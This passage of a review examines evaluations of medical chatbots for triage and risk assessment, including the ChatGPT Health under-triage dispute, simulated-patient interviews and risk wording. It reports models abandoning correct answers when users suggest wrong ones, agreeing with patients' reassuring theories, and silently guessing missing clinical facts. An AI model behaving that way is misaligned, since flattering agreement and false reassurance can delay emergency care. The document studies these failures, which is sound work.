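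The size of that remaining gap depends partly on the test. The whole case includes every result the real doctors obtained, and some, such as a biopsy, can reveal the diagnosis. The simulated patient gives short answers and only to the model's questions, whereas a real patient may volunteer a crucial detail or forget one. The journal also selects unusual cases that teach doctors something, so a chatbot would probably do better with ordinary illness. Neither *Hx2Dx* nor *DIPSY* included the companies' most capable models. Only studies with real users can show how often these failures happen in practice, but the swap is good evidence that a high score on written cases is a poor measure of a model's ability to interview.

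### How the patient describes the illness

Mohamed and colleagues also changed how the simulated patients spoke while keeping their medical records the same. Education made the most difference, with models diagnosing the most educated patients correctly 7 to 8 percentage points more often than the least educated. Accuracy also fell when patients spoke broken English or had manual jobs. Anxiety and frustration made only a modest difference, unlike the emotional wording that Gourabathina and colleagues tested on written descriptions.

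In one example, a patient with heart failure described rapid weight gain and swelling. The model asked about breathlessness when lying flat, a typical sign of the disease, and reached the right diagnosis. When the patient instead talked about eating too much salt, the model suggested a digestive problem.

Wording may be only part of the reason for the difference, because the most educated patients could also give the model hints and the least educated left out facts. The instructions allowed patients with medical training to suggest diagnoses, and in the sample reply for a graduate degree, the patient mentions a possible gallbladder inflammation. In another sample reply, a patient who cannot read says that he doesn't know exactly when the pain began. Real patients differ in these ways too, so the disadvantage is still a concern. But even a model that understood plain speech perfectly would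 have to ask for the missing date in another way, such as by asking whether the pain was already there last weekend. A developer can find such problems by running each test case with several kinds of speaker and reporting the worst result as well as the average.

### Giving way to suggestions

Patients often have their own theory about what is wrong. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would stick to a correct answer when someone suggested others. Each model first chose between the right answer to a medical question and one wrong answer. If it chose correctly, the researchers proposed another wrong answer at each turn and asked the model to stick or switch. In a second version, they removed the right answer, so the model had to stick to "none of the above".

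GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, usually kept the right answer when the wrong options came one at a time. On difficult cases from the JAMA medical journals, it scored 76.2% this way and 78.5% with all the options at once. GPT-4o's score fell from 69.2% with all the options at once to 52.5% with one at a time. Both models were less likely to stick with "none of the above", which GPT-5.2 kept to the end in 49.0% of the JAMA cases and GPT-4o in 19.2%.

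The researchers then checked whether the models could tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. After a model had rightly chosen "none of the above", they suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9% of the correct suggestions and 20.1% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 94.4% of the correct suggestions and 53.0% of the wrong ones, so its agreement gave patients little reason to be more confident in their own theories.

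The averages across all 17 models probably exaggerate the problem. On MedQA, models scored 16.4 points lower on average when they had to defend the right answer than when they saw all the options at once. More than half of that loss comes from three Qwen 3 models, and without them the average loss is about 7.6 points. Those three kept the right answer to the end in about 6% of MedQA questions and 13% of the others, almost the same as if they had tossed a coin at every turn (1 in 16 over four turns and 1 in 8 over three). This looks more like a technical problem in running those models than a tendency to agree with people.

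For a risk assessor, the closest equivalent to "none of the above" is "I can't tell yet". If a patient replies "so it's probably just heartburn?" and the model agrees, it has given false reassurance without enough information. The researchers worded their suggestions neutrally, and a frightened patient, or a relative who plays down the symptoms, might be more persuasive. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.2, so developers need to repeat the test on the model they plan to use.

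### Recognising when a score is possible

The tests so far require a diagnosis. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether models recognise when the known facts are enough for a risk score, a skill that risk assessment depends on. The researchers gave eight models short descriptions of invented patients and asked whether each patient met a score's threshold. The models could answer "unable to determine", and the researchers used only scores that the model had already explained correctly.

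Every model was right at least 93% of the time when given complete descriptions. When a missing fact could have changed the result, the models detected this in only 11% (GPT-5.2) to 64% of cases, or 36% to 73% when prompted to reason step by step.

The correct answer follows from a simple calculation. Let $S_{\min}$ be the total if every missing item gets its lowest possible number of points, $S_{\max}$ the total if every missing item gets its highest, and $T$ the threshold. Then

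$$\text{result} = \begin{cases} \text{threshold met} & \text{if } S_{\min} \ge T \\ \text{threshold not met} & \text{if } S_{\max} < T \\ \text{unable to determine} & \text{if } S_{\min} < T \le S_{\max} \end{cases}$$

One patient was a 46-year-old man with an inflamed pancreas. The Glasgow-Imrie score has eight items, and 3 points or more mean severe disease. Four of his items were normal and four were missing, so his total could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro identified the missing items, assessed three of them as unlikely to be abnormal, and answered that the disease was not severe. That may be a reasonable guess, but a doctor reading the answer would think the score had ruled out severe disease. In 82% of the errors made with step-by-step prompts, the models likewise assumed a plausible value for a missing fact.

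Adding strongly worded warnings against guessing to step-by-step prompts made six of the eight models better at recognising when an important fact was missing. But four models got worse at cases where the known facts were enough to determine the result. Having the models check their own answers did not help.

### Building the conversation around the facts

Developers can use an ordinary program to determine when the language model should stop asking questions. The program lists the required facts, marks each one "yes", "no" or "unknown", and has the model keep asking until the unknown facts can no longer change which side of the threshold the total falls on. The COVID-19 chatbot for children had no such rule.

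In an invented conversation that illustrates the rule, a 70-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation asks a chatbot whether she is at high risk of a stroke. The chatbot uses CHADS₂, a simpler predecessor of the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score. CHADS₂ gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

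| What she has told the chatbot | Recorded as | Possible total |
|---|---|---|
| She is 70 | Age 75 or over: no | 0–5 |
| Her heart is fine apart from its rhythm | Heart failure: no | 0–4 |
| She takes tablets for her blood pressure | High blood pressure: yes | 1–4 |
| She can't remember a test for diabetes | Diabetes: unknown | 1–4 |
| She has never had a stroke | Stroke or TIA: no | 1–2 |
| Last spring her words came out wrong for ten minutes | Stroke or TIA: probable | 3–4 |

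After the fifth answer, a system that recorded "unknown" as "no" would have given her 1 point and told her that her risk was not high. The program withholds the score because diabetes could still raise the total to 2. She may not know what counts as a stroke, so the program has the model ask again in everyday words whether she has ever had a drooping face, a weak arm or trouble speaking, even for a few minutes. If the episode she describes was a TIA, her total is at least 3 and diabetes no longer affects the result. The chatbot can now tell her that her risk is probably high and that a doctor should assess the episode promptly.

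The rule protects her from missing answers but not from wrong ones. If she had known she did not have diabetes, the total after the fifth answer would have been exactly 1, and the program would have allowed a reassuring score based on her mistaken "no" about strokes. The required questions should therefore describe symptoms instead of relying on disease names. The program should also recalculate whenever an answer changes and tell her clearly if an earlier result no longer holds.

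The chatbot can say that the risk is high as soon as the lowest possible total score reaches the threshold, but it must wait until no missing fact could change the answer before saying that the risk is low. Some symptoms should get a response before the chatbot calculates a score. If a patient writes that she is having trouble speaking now, the chatbot should tell her to call an ambulance before it asks anything else.

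This design also makes it harder for a patient to lower her score by explaining away a symptom. If she adds that she was probably just tired last spring, the recorded symptom and the total stay the same. She might still persuade the language model to change the record, so the program should keep her original words for a clinician to check.

Without a scoring formula, a developer can instead run the model with every possible combination of the missing answers. Five missing yes-or-no answers would take 32 runs. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the system should ask more questions or refer the patient to a clinician. None of these studies tested that approach. The developer can also apply the MINT result by collecting the facts in one session and, once they are complete, giving them to a new session with the risk question. Ravenda and colleagues similarly suggest using one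 model to interview the patient and another to make the diagnosis.

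## Testing for missed emergencies and the dispute over ChatGPT Health

A chatbot that gives advice on urgency does the most harm when it tells someone with an emergency to wait. This is a form of under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the reference standard calls for. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than the standard calls for. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Seven weeks later, *Nature Medicine* published a test in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Another group then ran the same cases on other models and got under-triage rates from 17% to 50%, depending on how they asked. Both groups published their prompts and answers, so readers can trace where each figure comes from.

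### Sixty vignettes in sixteen variants

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, started from 30 scenarios, such as a sore throat, a growing mole and an asthma attack. They wrote each one as two vignettes (short patient descriptions), one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians on the team used clinical guidelines to choose the correct level of urgency:

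- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: book a doctor's appointment in the coming weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: get emergency care at a hospital straight away

Half of the 60 vignettes had one correct level, and the other half were edge cases for which the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as poor insurance, and whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion, such as a friend's remark that it was nothing serious. Each of these four details had two options, which made 16 variants per vignette and 960 answers in all.

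Every prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its advice in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. The table shows the results for vignettes with one correct level.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
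| A | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

All 33 missed emergencies received a C. Most of the over-triaged patients in the top row were advised to book a doctor's appointment, and none to go to the emergency department.

On the 30 edge-case vignettes, 96% of answers were acceptable, but a program that always answered C would have scored 93%. This is because 24 of the vignettes allowed C or D and another 4 allowed B or C.

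### Two diseases behind the 52%

The four emergency vignettes describe only two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Ramaswamy and colleagues list the misses for each vignette in their supplement.

| Answers that missed the emergency | Symptoms only | With findings |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
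| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The 16 variants change little that matters medically, so answers about the same patient tend to agree, and 64 answers carry much less information than 64 separate emergencies would. If $n$ answers come in groups of $m$ about the same patient, and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers within a group, the effective sample size is

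$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is 64, $m$ is 32, and the misses in the table imply a $\rho$ of about 0.67, which gives about 3 independent answers. That estimate is rough because it comes from only two patients, but it supports an objection in the peer reviews published with *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. An anonymous reviewer wrote that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variants hardly affect its answers.

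The same reviewer had asked about the small number of emergencies, so the researchers tested four more: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Across all six emergencies, it missed 33 of 192, or 17%. The researchers ran these tests on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main ones, so OpenAI may have changed the product in between.

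The rate also depends on which cases the physicians counted as clear emergencies. They accepted either C or D for suspected appendicitis and upper gut bleeding, for example. ChatGPT Health chose C in 72.7% of its answers to vignettes where both were acceptable. If the physicians had required D for all of those vignettes, the under-triage rate would have been about 70%.

The published summaries left most of this out. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, reports that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. It does not mention that these cases were four vignettes about two diseases. Ranji, a patient-safety expert whom readers had good reason to trust, repeated the figure in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* and advised patients not to use public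 chatbots for triage.

### How urgent is the asthma attack?

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours. Four uses of a rescue inhaler have helped only partly. In the version with findings, the patient can blow out air at only 62% of their best rate, and their blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. People usually breathe fast during an asthma attack, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean the patient is tiring. In some answers, ChatGPT Health mentioned the raised level but discounted it, for instance because the patient was still speaking in full sentences.

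The symptom-only version omits the carbon dioxide result and the breathing test, but the correct answer is still D. A physician who later audited the vignettes for the second research group disagreed with D for both versions. That is one opinion against three, and the raised carbon dioxide is a strong reason to side with the three on the version with findings. The symptom-only version is more debatable. A doctor who would not send this patient to the emergency department would probably still want to see them the same day, and the scale has no such option.

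### Remarks from friends, and the patient's race

Ramaswamy and colleagues report that recommendations in edge cases were more likely to shift when family or friends played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The recommendation changed in 8 of 240 answers (3.3%) without a remark from someone else and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one. These counts give an unadjusted odds ratio of 4.5, or (32/208) / (8/232). The 11.7 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes.

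The remarks included false alarms as well as false reassurance, and the odds ratio includes changes in both directions. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent. The advice was still acceptable after 30 of the 32 changes that followed a remark. In vignettes where the only correct level was C or D, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (13.4%) than without (17.9%), but this difference may be due to chance. The study therefore shows that other people's opinions can influence borderline advice, but it does not show that a reassuring friend makes ChatGPT Health miss emergencies.

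The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but the test was too small to rule one out. Under-triage was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, and the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients. In ketoacidosis cases that included laboratory results, ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 4 of 8 answers about Black patients and 1 of 8 about white patients. If race made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 28% of such tests.

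### A crisis banner that comes and goes

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to a suicide crisis line. One vignette describes a 27-year-old who has thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, even though such results do not make the patient any safer.

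After a reviewer asked for more cases, the researchers added five scenarios, bringing the total to seven. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers and never appeared for 10 of the 14 vignettes, which is strong evidence that users cannot rely on it.

The evidence is weaker for the further claim by Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior researcher, that the alert banners were "inverted relative to clinical risk". In the supplement, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers when patients had active suicidal thoughts and had named a method, and in 23 of 96 when they had active thoughts but no method. Each count comes entirely from one of three scenarios. The researchers told the reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and clinical severity.

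They counted only the banner, so an answer that gave a crisis line in its text but showed no banner would have counted as a failure. But chatbots often leave crisis help out of the text too. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 answers, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4.

### OpenAI's reply

Brianna Bower, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT Health's "performance in real-world scenarios". Medical Economics reports that the company's main reason is that it built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. OpenAI also told Pulse Today that it continuously updates the model.

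The objection is fair in that the prompt told the chatbot not to ask questions. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health does better in conversation, where other models have asked the wrong questions or settled on an answer too early. Ramaswamy and colleagues assume the opposite, that the chatbot is unlikely to do better with incomplete information from real patients than with tidy vignettes, but neither side tested its assumption.

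### The same vignettes in four formats

*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) tested how much the exam-like prompt mattered. In the latest version, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered all 60 vignettes. The vignettes either kept their original wording or were rewritten in a patient's own words, and the models replied with a letter or in free text. Two other language models then assigned a letter to each free-text reply.

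| Wording | Reply | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's language | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's language | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than 6 points, but the under-triage rate tripled. That rate comes from the same four vignettes as the 52%, so a few different answers can change it substantially. The two letter formats produced 8 and 10 misses out of 48 emergencies, all on the symptom-only asthma attack.

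All the free-text misses in the patient's language were one urgency level too low. A typical reply about ketoacidosis described only by its symptoms told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The judges scored this as C, "within 24–48 hours", because they were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions. A patient who followed the reply could be in hospital within the hour, even though a C score allows a wait of up to two days.

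About 60% of the 720 free-text replies made the advice to seek emergency care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore describe each reply as the first turn of a conversation that their test did not continue. They identified these features by searching for keywords, so the percentages are approximate.

Tests on smaller models give some idea of where the answer format has its effect. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, ran the vignettes on three open models whose internal activity they could read. With the patient's wording, free text raised accuracy by 16.7 points in Gemma 3 4B but lowered it by 10 points in the larger Gemma 3 12B. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether emergency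 care was an acceptable answer. It had an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 on activity from the vignette, in both formats, but did worse on activity from just before the model chose its letter. The models' internal activity seems to contain information about how urgent a case is, and some of that information seems to be lost when they pick an answer. The AUCs are probably too high, because the researchers held out one vignette at a time and left the paired vignette about the same patient in the training data. This affects both formats equally, so the comparison between them is still useful.

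### How the second group narrowed its claim

In the first version of their study, from March 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that the format caused the failures and that natural conversation would mostly fix them. They tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own, and accuracy was 6.4 points higher with patient-style messages and free-text replies. The most striking result came from an asthma case that they ran 25 times per model in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and 25 times in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended it when choosing a letter but did all 25 times in free text. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

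The effect reversed on the original 60 vignettes, where free text in the patient's language scored 3.1 points lower than the original prompt. The researchers then withdrew the general claim that natural interaction restores triage accuracy, and changed the title and conclusions. They had attributed the failures to the format instead of the model's ability, but now conclude that measured accuracy depends on the format. Their design could not support the earlier claim about the cause because each format produced new replies. A different score may mean that the judges read the same advice differently, or that the model gave different advice.

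They attribute the reversal partly to the first study's scenarios, which were written by language models and often lacked measurements. That study also changed several parts of the prompt at once.

### What survives on each side

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region, so they could not examine how its crisis banner behaves or how the product handles a real conversation. Their main comparison also used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four emergency prompts in that comparison, so the other models' 17% should be compared with 25%, not 52%.

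Results from a single variant can also be misleading. On that variant of the asthma vignette with findings, ChatGPT Health correctly answered D, but it answered C on 13 of the other 15 variants. The six models answered the same prompt correctly in all 12 runs, but nobody knows how they would have done on the other 15.

The second group ran all 16 variants of the two symptom-only emergencies on two models. The table shows how many of the 16 answers recommended emergency care.

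| Model or product | Asthma | Ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 1 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 9 |

These results are the most useful in the dispute because all three systems received the same prompts in the same format. GPT-5.2 sent every asthma patient to the emergency department and ChatGPT Health sent only one, so the format alone cannot explain ChatGPT Health's failure. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about ketoacidosis in all 8 variants that had no remark from another person, but in only 1 of the 8 that included such a remark. This effect is much more dangerous than the shifts Ramaswamy and colleagues found in edge cases, and it occurred in a clear emergency.

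The 52% figure therefore does not estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in use, but the individual failures are real. In the 5 worst answers, ChatGPT Health identified ketoacidosis from laboratory results but still advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. The second group does not dispute that this vignette describes an emergency, and the models it tested got it right in every format. The evidence that format can greatly change a measured rate is also sound, and it applies equally to favourable and alarming results.

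### Newer models

Mount Sinai announced that the team would test updated versions of ChatGPT Health. Without such a retest, the closest evidence comes from general chatbots. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health did worst. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk answers (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11 (22%). Over-triage was between 5% and 7% of all answers, so ChatGPT-5.5 did not get its lower under-triage rate by routinely recommending more urgent care than needed. The cases and scoring differ from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so the figures do not show how much OpenAI's models have improved since January.

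A chatbot's stated confidence does not help identify missed emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 missed emergencies across 112 vignettes, and the chatbots gave all 23 answers with high confidence. ChatGPT Health's confidence also did not predict its errors once Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers about the same vignette.

### Building a better test

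A sound test needs many different emergencies, because extra variants of the same patient add little. The emergencies should include diseases that get worse over hours as well as textbook cases such as stroke. Testers should report the misses for each disease, so that readers can see whether one disease accounts for most of the total. Variants are still worth running on every emergency, because the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 would not have shown up without them.

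Several clinicians outside the research team should set the reference standard by judging the cases independently. The three physicians in the ChatGPT Health study agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but all three were authors and worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. The second group's auditor reviewed 15 disputed free-text results and would have chosen a level within the accepted range for fewer than half. When clinicians disagree about a vignette, testers should report the disagreement instead of counting every answer below the chosen level as a model's error. The clinicians also need to judge each version of a vignette separately, because removing a laboratory result can change the right answer. The urgency scale should separate "today" from "within 24–48 hours".

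Testers should write each case both as a tidy summary and as a patient would type it, and collect both letter answers and free-text replies. If the results differ, clinicians can read the replies and check whether the advice changed or only its score. Developers should test with the exact instructions their product will use. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues added instructions to think like a frontline clinician, GPT-5.3 Instant got 90.0% of vignettes right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 66.7%, so the same instructions may not suit every model.

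The test should also let the chatbot ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, and call this the most important experiment missing from the field. For a patient with type 1 diabetes who is thirsty and nauseated, an invented script might look like this:

| If the chatbot asks about | The patient replies |
|---|---|
| Blood sugar | "My meter says 320." |
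| Ketones | "I don't have any strips." |
| Vomiting | "Not yet, but I feel sick." |
| Anything not in the script | "I'm not sure." |

A scripted patient gives information about blood sugar only if the chatbot asks, and every chatbot that asks gets the same answer. Testers can then record whether the chatbot recommended emergency care, how many turns it took, and whether it gave false reassurance during the conversation. A script cannot reproduce a confused or frightened patient, but it keeps the test the same for every system.

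Studies should report under-triage and over-triage separately, because overall accuracy doesn't distinguish them. On the 60 vignettes of the ChatGPT Health study, a program that always answered C would be right 63% of the time and miss all four clear emergencies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models, but half of its 50 vignettes were emergencies, so a program that always recommended the emergency department would be right 50% of the time and miss no emergencies.

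Testers must also define what counts as a miss before they start. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17%, but the study with the lowest rate counted only errors that could cause harm. A buyer who compared these rates without reading the definitions might choose the less safe tool.

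## What patients understand and do

The triage tests assess only the chatbot's reply, not what patients do with it. Patients may not read, believe or act on correct advice. They may also ignore bad advice, so an error in the reply doesn't always lead to harm.

### A randomised trial with the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied what users decided to do after getting advice from a language model. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, where the lead author works, they registered their plan before the trial and chose 1,298 participants to match the UK adult population. Participants read scenarios written by doctors. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) mentions a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out, and a new mother who is always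 exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as see a GP or go to hospital.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used its usual sources, mostly search engines. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models on their own identified the condition 95% of the time and the right action 56% of the time. People who used the models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. People who used search engines identified the condition over 40% of the time, and the models' users chose the right action no more often than the control group.

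The choice of care level matters more for safety than the diagnosis, although the fall from 95% to 35% in correct diagnoses attracted the most attention. Users chose the right level of care only about 12 points less often than the models alone, which were wrong more than four times in ten. Even if users had passed on every fact and followed every reply, they would often have chosen the wrong level of care. The 35% measures participants' own conclusions, and some participants ignored a correct diagnosis from the chatbot.

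The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that users often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading information (Nature Asia, 2026). The replies also tended to mix good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart.

In one pair of conversations, both participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain, including a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o correctly advised getting help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. The difference matters to a doctor because sudden onset is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, although Science News presents it as a small change in wording with a large effect. The second user left out the most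 important fact, and GPT-4o should have asked how quickly the pain began before suggesting rest.

### Real patients and newer models

The participants were playing patients, which may have made the task easier in some ways and harder in others. They felt no pain, had nothing at stake, and could answer follow-up questions only from a doctor's description of the case. But that description also gave them help that real patients don't have.

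The models are also two years old. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News that their medical knowledge was not the problem, and more recent models still miss important questions when they interview simulated patients. But current models might do better, especially at choosing the right action, which these three did poorly even without a user.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot identifies the causes of real symptoms more accurately when it leads the interview. In the Fitbit app, 13,917 Americans described their symptoms to a version of Google's Gemini. One group led the conversation, as people do with an ordinary chatbot. In four other groups, the researchers instructed the model to draw out more information. They counted the model as accurate if its five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant reported receiving from a health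 professional. Accuracy was about 28% higher, on average, when the model led the interview. It was 77.5% with standard medical questions and 72.1% with questions the model chose itself, a difference that may be due to chance.

Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some already had that diagnosis before the chat, so they may have described their illness with the answer in mind. Still, the study is good evidence that a chatbot can draw out much of what users would otherwise leave out. It measured the accuracy of the suggestions but not what people did after reading them.

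*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) did record whether patients went on to see a doctor. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients with an urgent-care appointment first chatted with AMIE, another Gemini-based system, and it suggested possible diagnoses. Of these patients, 98 attended their appointment. Of the other two, neither of whom came to harm, one had recovered and one was outside the state, so the clinic had to cancel her video visit.

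A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. The true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3%, because when none of $n$ cases has a problem, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about $3/n$. The clinic had also taken unusual precautions. Staff had already ruled out emergencies, AMIE presented its diagnoses as possibilities to discuss with a doctor, and the supervising physician spoke to each patient straight after the chat. The study shows that an assessment need not put patients off a visit they have already booked, but not how it affects someone alone at home who is still deciding whether to book.

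### How a number becomes a word

A July 2026 study by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that language models were consistent but miscalibrated when putting risks into words. The researchers gave the models sets of 100 simulated risk estimates. Each set was centred on a value from 5% to 95%, with the estimates either tightly or loosely grouped. The models chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was.

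The calibration score is roughly the share of comparisons in which a stronger phrase went with a higher number, minus a penalty for phrases the model never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models stuck to phrases such as "somewhat certain" however widely the estimates varied. GPT-5.4 always gave the same phrase for the same input, even where its calibration was poor.

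The low uncertainty score is partly due to the test itself. Even the most loosely grouped estimates mostly fell within about 14 percentage points of their average, so "completely uncertain" hardly described any of them, yet a model lost points for never using the phrase. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored uncertainty by the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, which is still too low for patients to rely on the model's description of how certain an estimate is.

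*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, from August 2026, tested how 19 models convert 11 expressions into probabilities and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put "possible" at about 51%, compared with about 37% for people. For "unlikely" and "likely", the models' values were on average about 5 points higher than people's (the two values added up to 96 points for models and 85 for people). The evidence that the gap is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" was weak.

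This gap could make a model's "unlikely" falsely reassuring. However, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that when models put numbers into words, they tended to overstate the likelihood compared with ranges set by experts. GPT-5.4 overstated it by only about 1 percentage point on average. The two studies used different words and mostly different models, so developers can't correct for the error by assuming it runs in one direction.

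Small risks are the hardest to put into words. In a test by the August researchers, GPT-5.5 turned numbers into words and then back into numbers, with an average error of 4.5 percentage points. That error is minor for a 60% risk but larger than a 3% risk itself.

### One risk in four wordings

Suppose that a system estimates a 3% risk that a girl with COVID-19 will become severely ill within 14 days. Her father might read any of these messages:

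| Message | What he still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| "Her risk is 3%." | Risk of what, by when, and what to do |
| "Of 100 children like her, about 3 become severely ill within 14 days." | What to do |
| "Her risk is low." | How low, by when, and what to do |
| "Her risk is low, but take her to hospital now if she struggles to breathe." | How low, and by when |

"3%" is exact, but a parent could take it to mean that the child's illness is 3% as bad as it could be. "3 in 100" makes clear that the figure describes a group of children, and makes it natural to add the outcome and the period. "Low" gives no number, so the parent might imagine 1 in 1,000. It also suggests that the risk is unimportant, but that depends on the outcome, and a 3% risk of a heart attack would be a reason to go to hospital.

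The last message is the safest of the four because it tells him when the estimate no longer applies. Suppose that 80% of the children who become severely ill first struggle to breathe at home, and that 5% of the others do too. These percentages are invented for the example. Among 1,000 children, the result is:

| | Become severely ill | Do not | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggles to breathe | 24 | 49 | 33% |
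| Does not | 6 | 921 | 0.6% |
| All | 30 | 970 | 3% |

Once she struggles to breathe, her risk is about 33%, and a father who remembers only the word "low" may wait too long. The instruction does not help the 6 children who become severely ill without struggling to breathe, so the message should also name other signs, such as blue lips or being hard to wake. A better message would combine the second wording with the instruction in the fourth and leave out "low".

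### Delayed care and needless visits

Researchers have little direct evidence of how often false reassurance from a language model delays care, or how often a false alarm leads to needless worry and visits. The 2026 review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that experiments on whether people follow chatbot advice relied largely on what participants said they intended to do.

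In KFF's poll, 42% of adults who had asked a chatbot about their physical health did not follow up with a health professional, TechTarget reports. This was more common among younger people on low incomes. Medical Economics' *1 in 3 adults now turn to AI for health advice* (2026) reports that 29% of the 1,343 adults polled had asked such a question, so the 42% figure is based on roughly 390 people. Many of those who did not follow up may not have needed a visit, so the figure does not measure delayed care.

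Users notice some bad advice. In a survey of more than 5,500 US adults by West Health (2026) and Gallup, 11% of recent users said AI had given them health advice they believed was unsafe. False reassurance is harder to notice because it sounds like good news.

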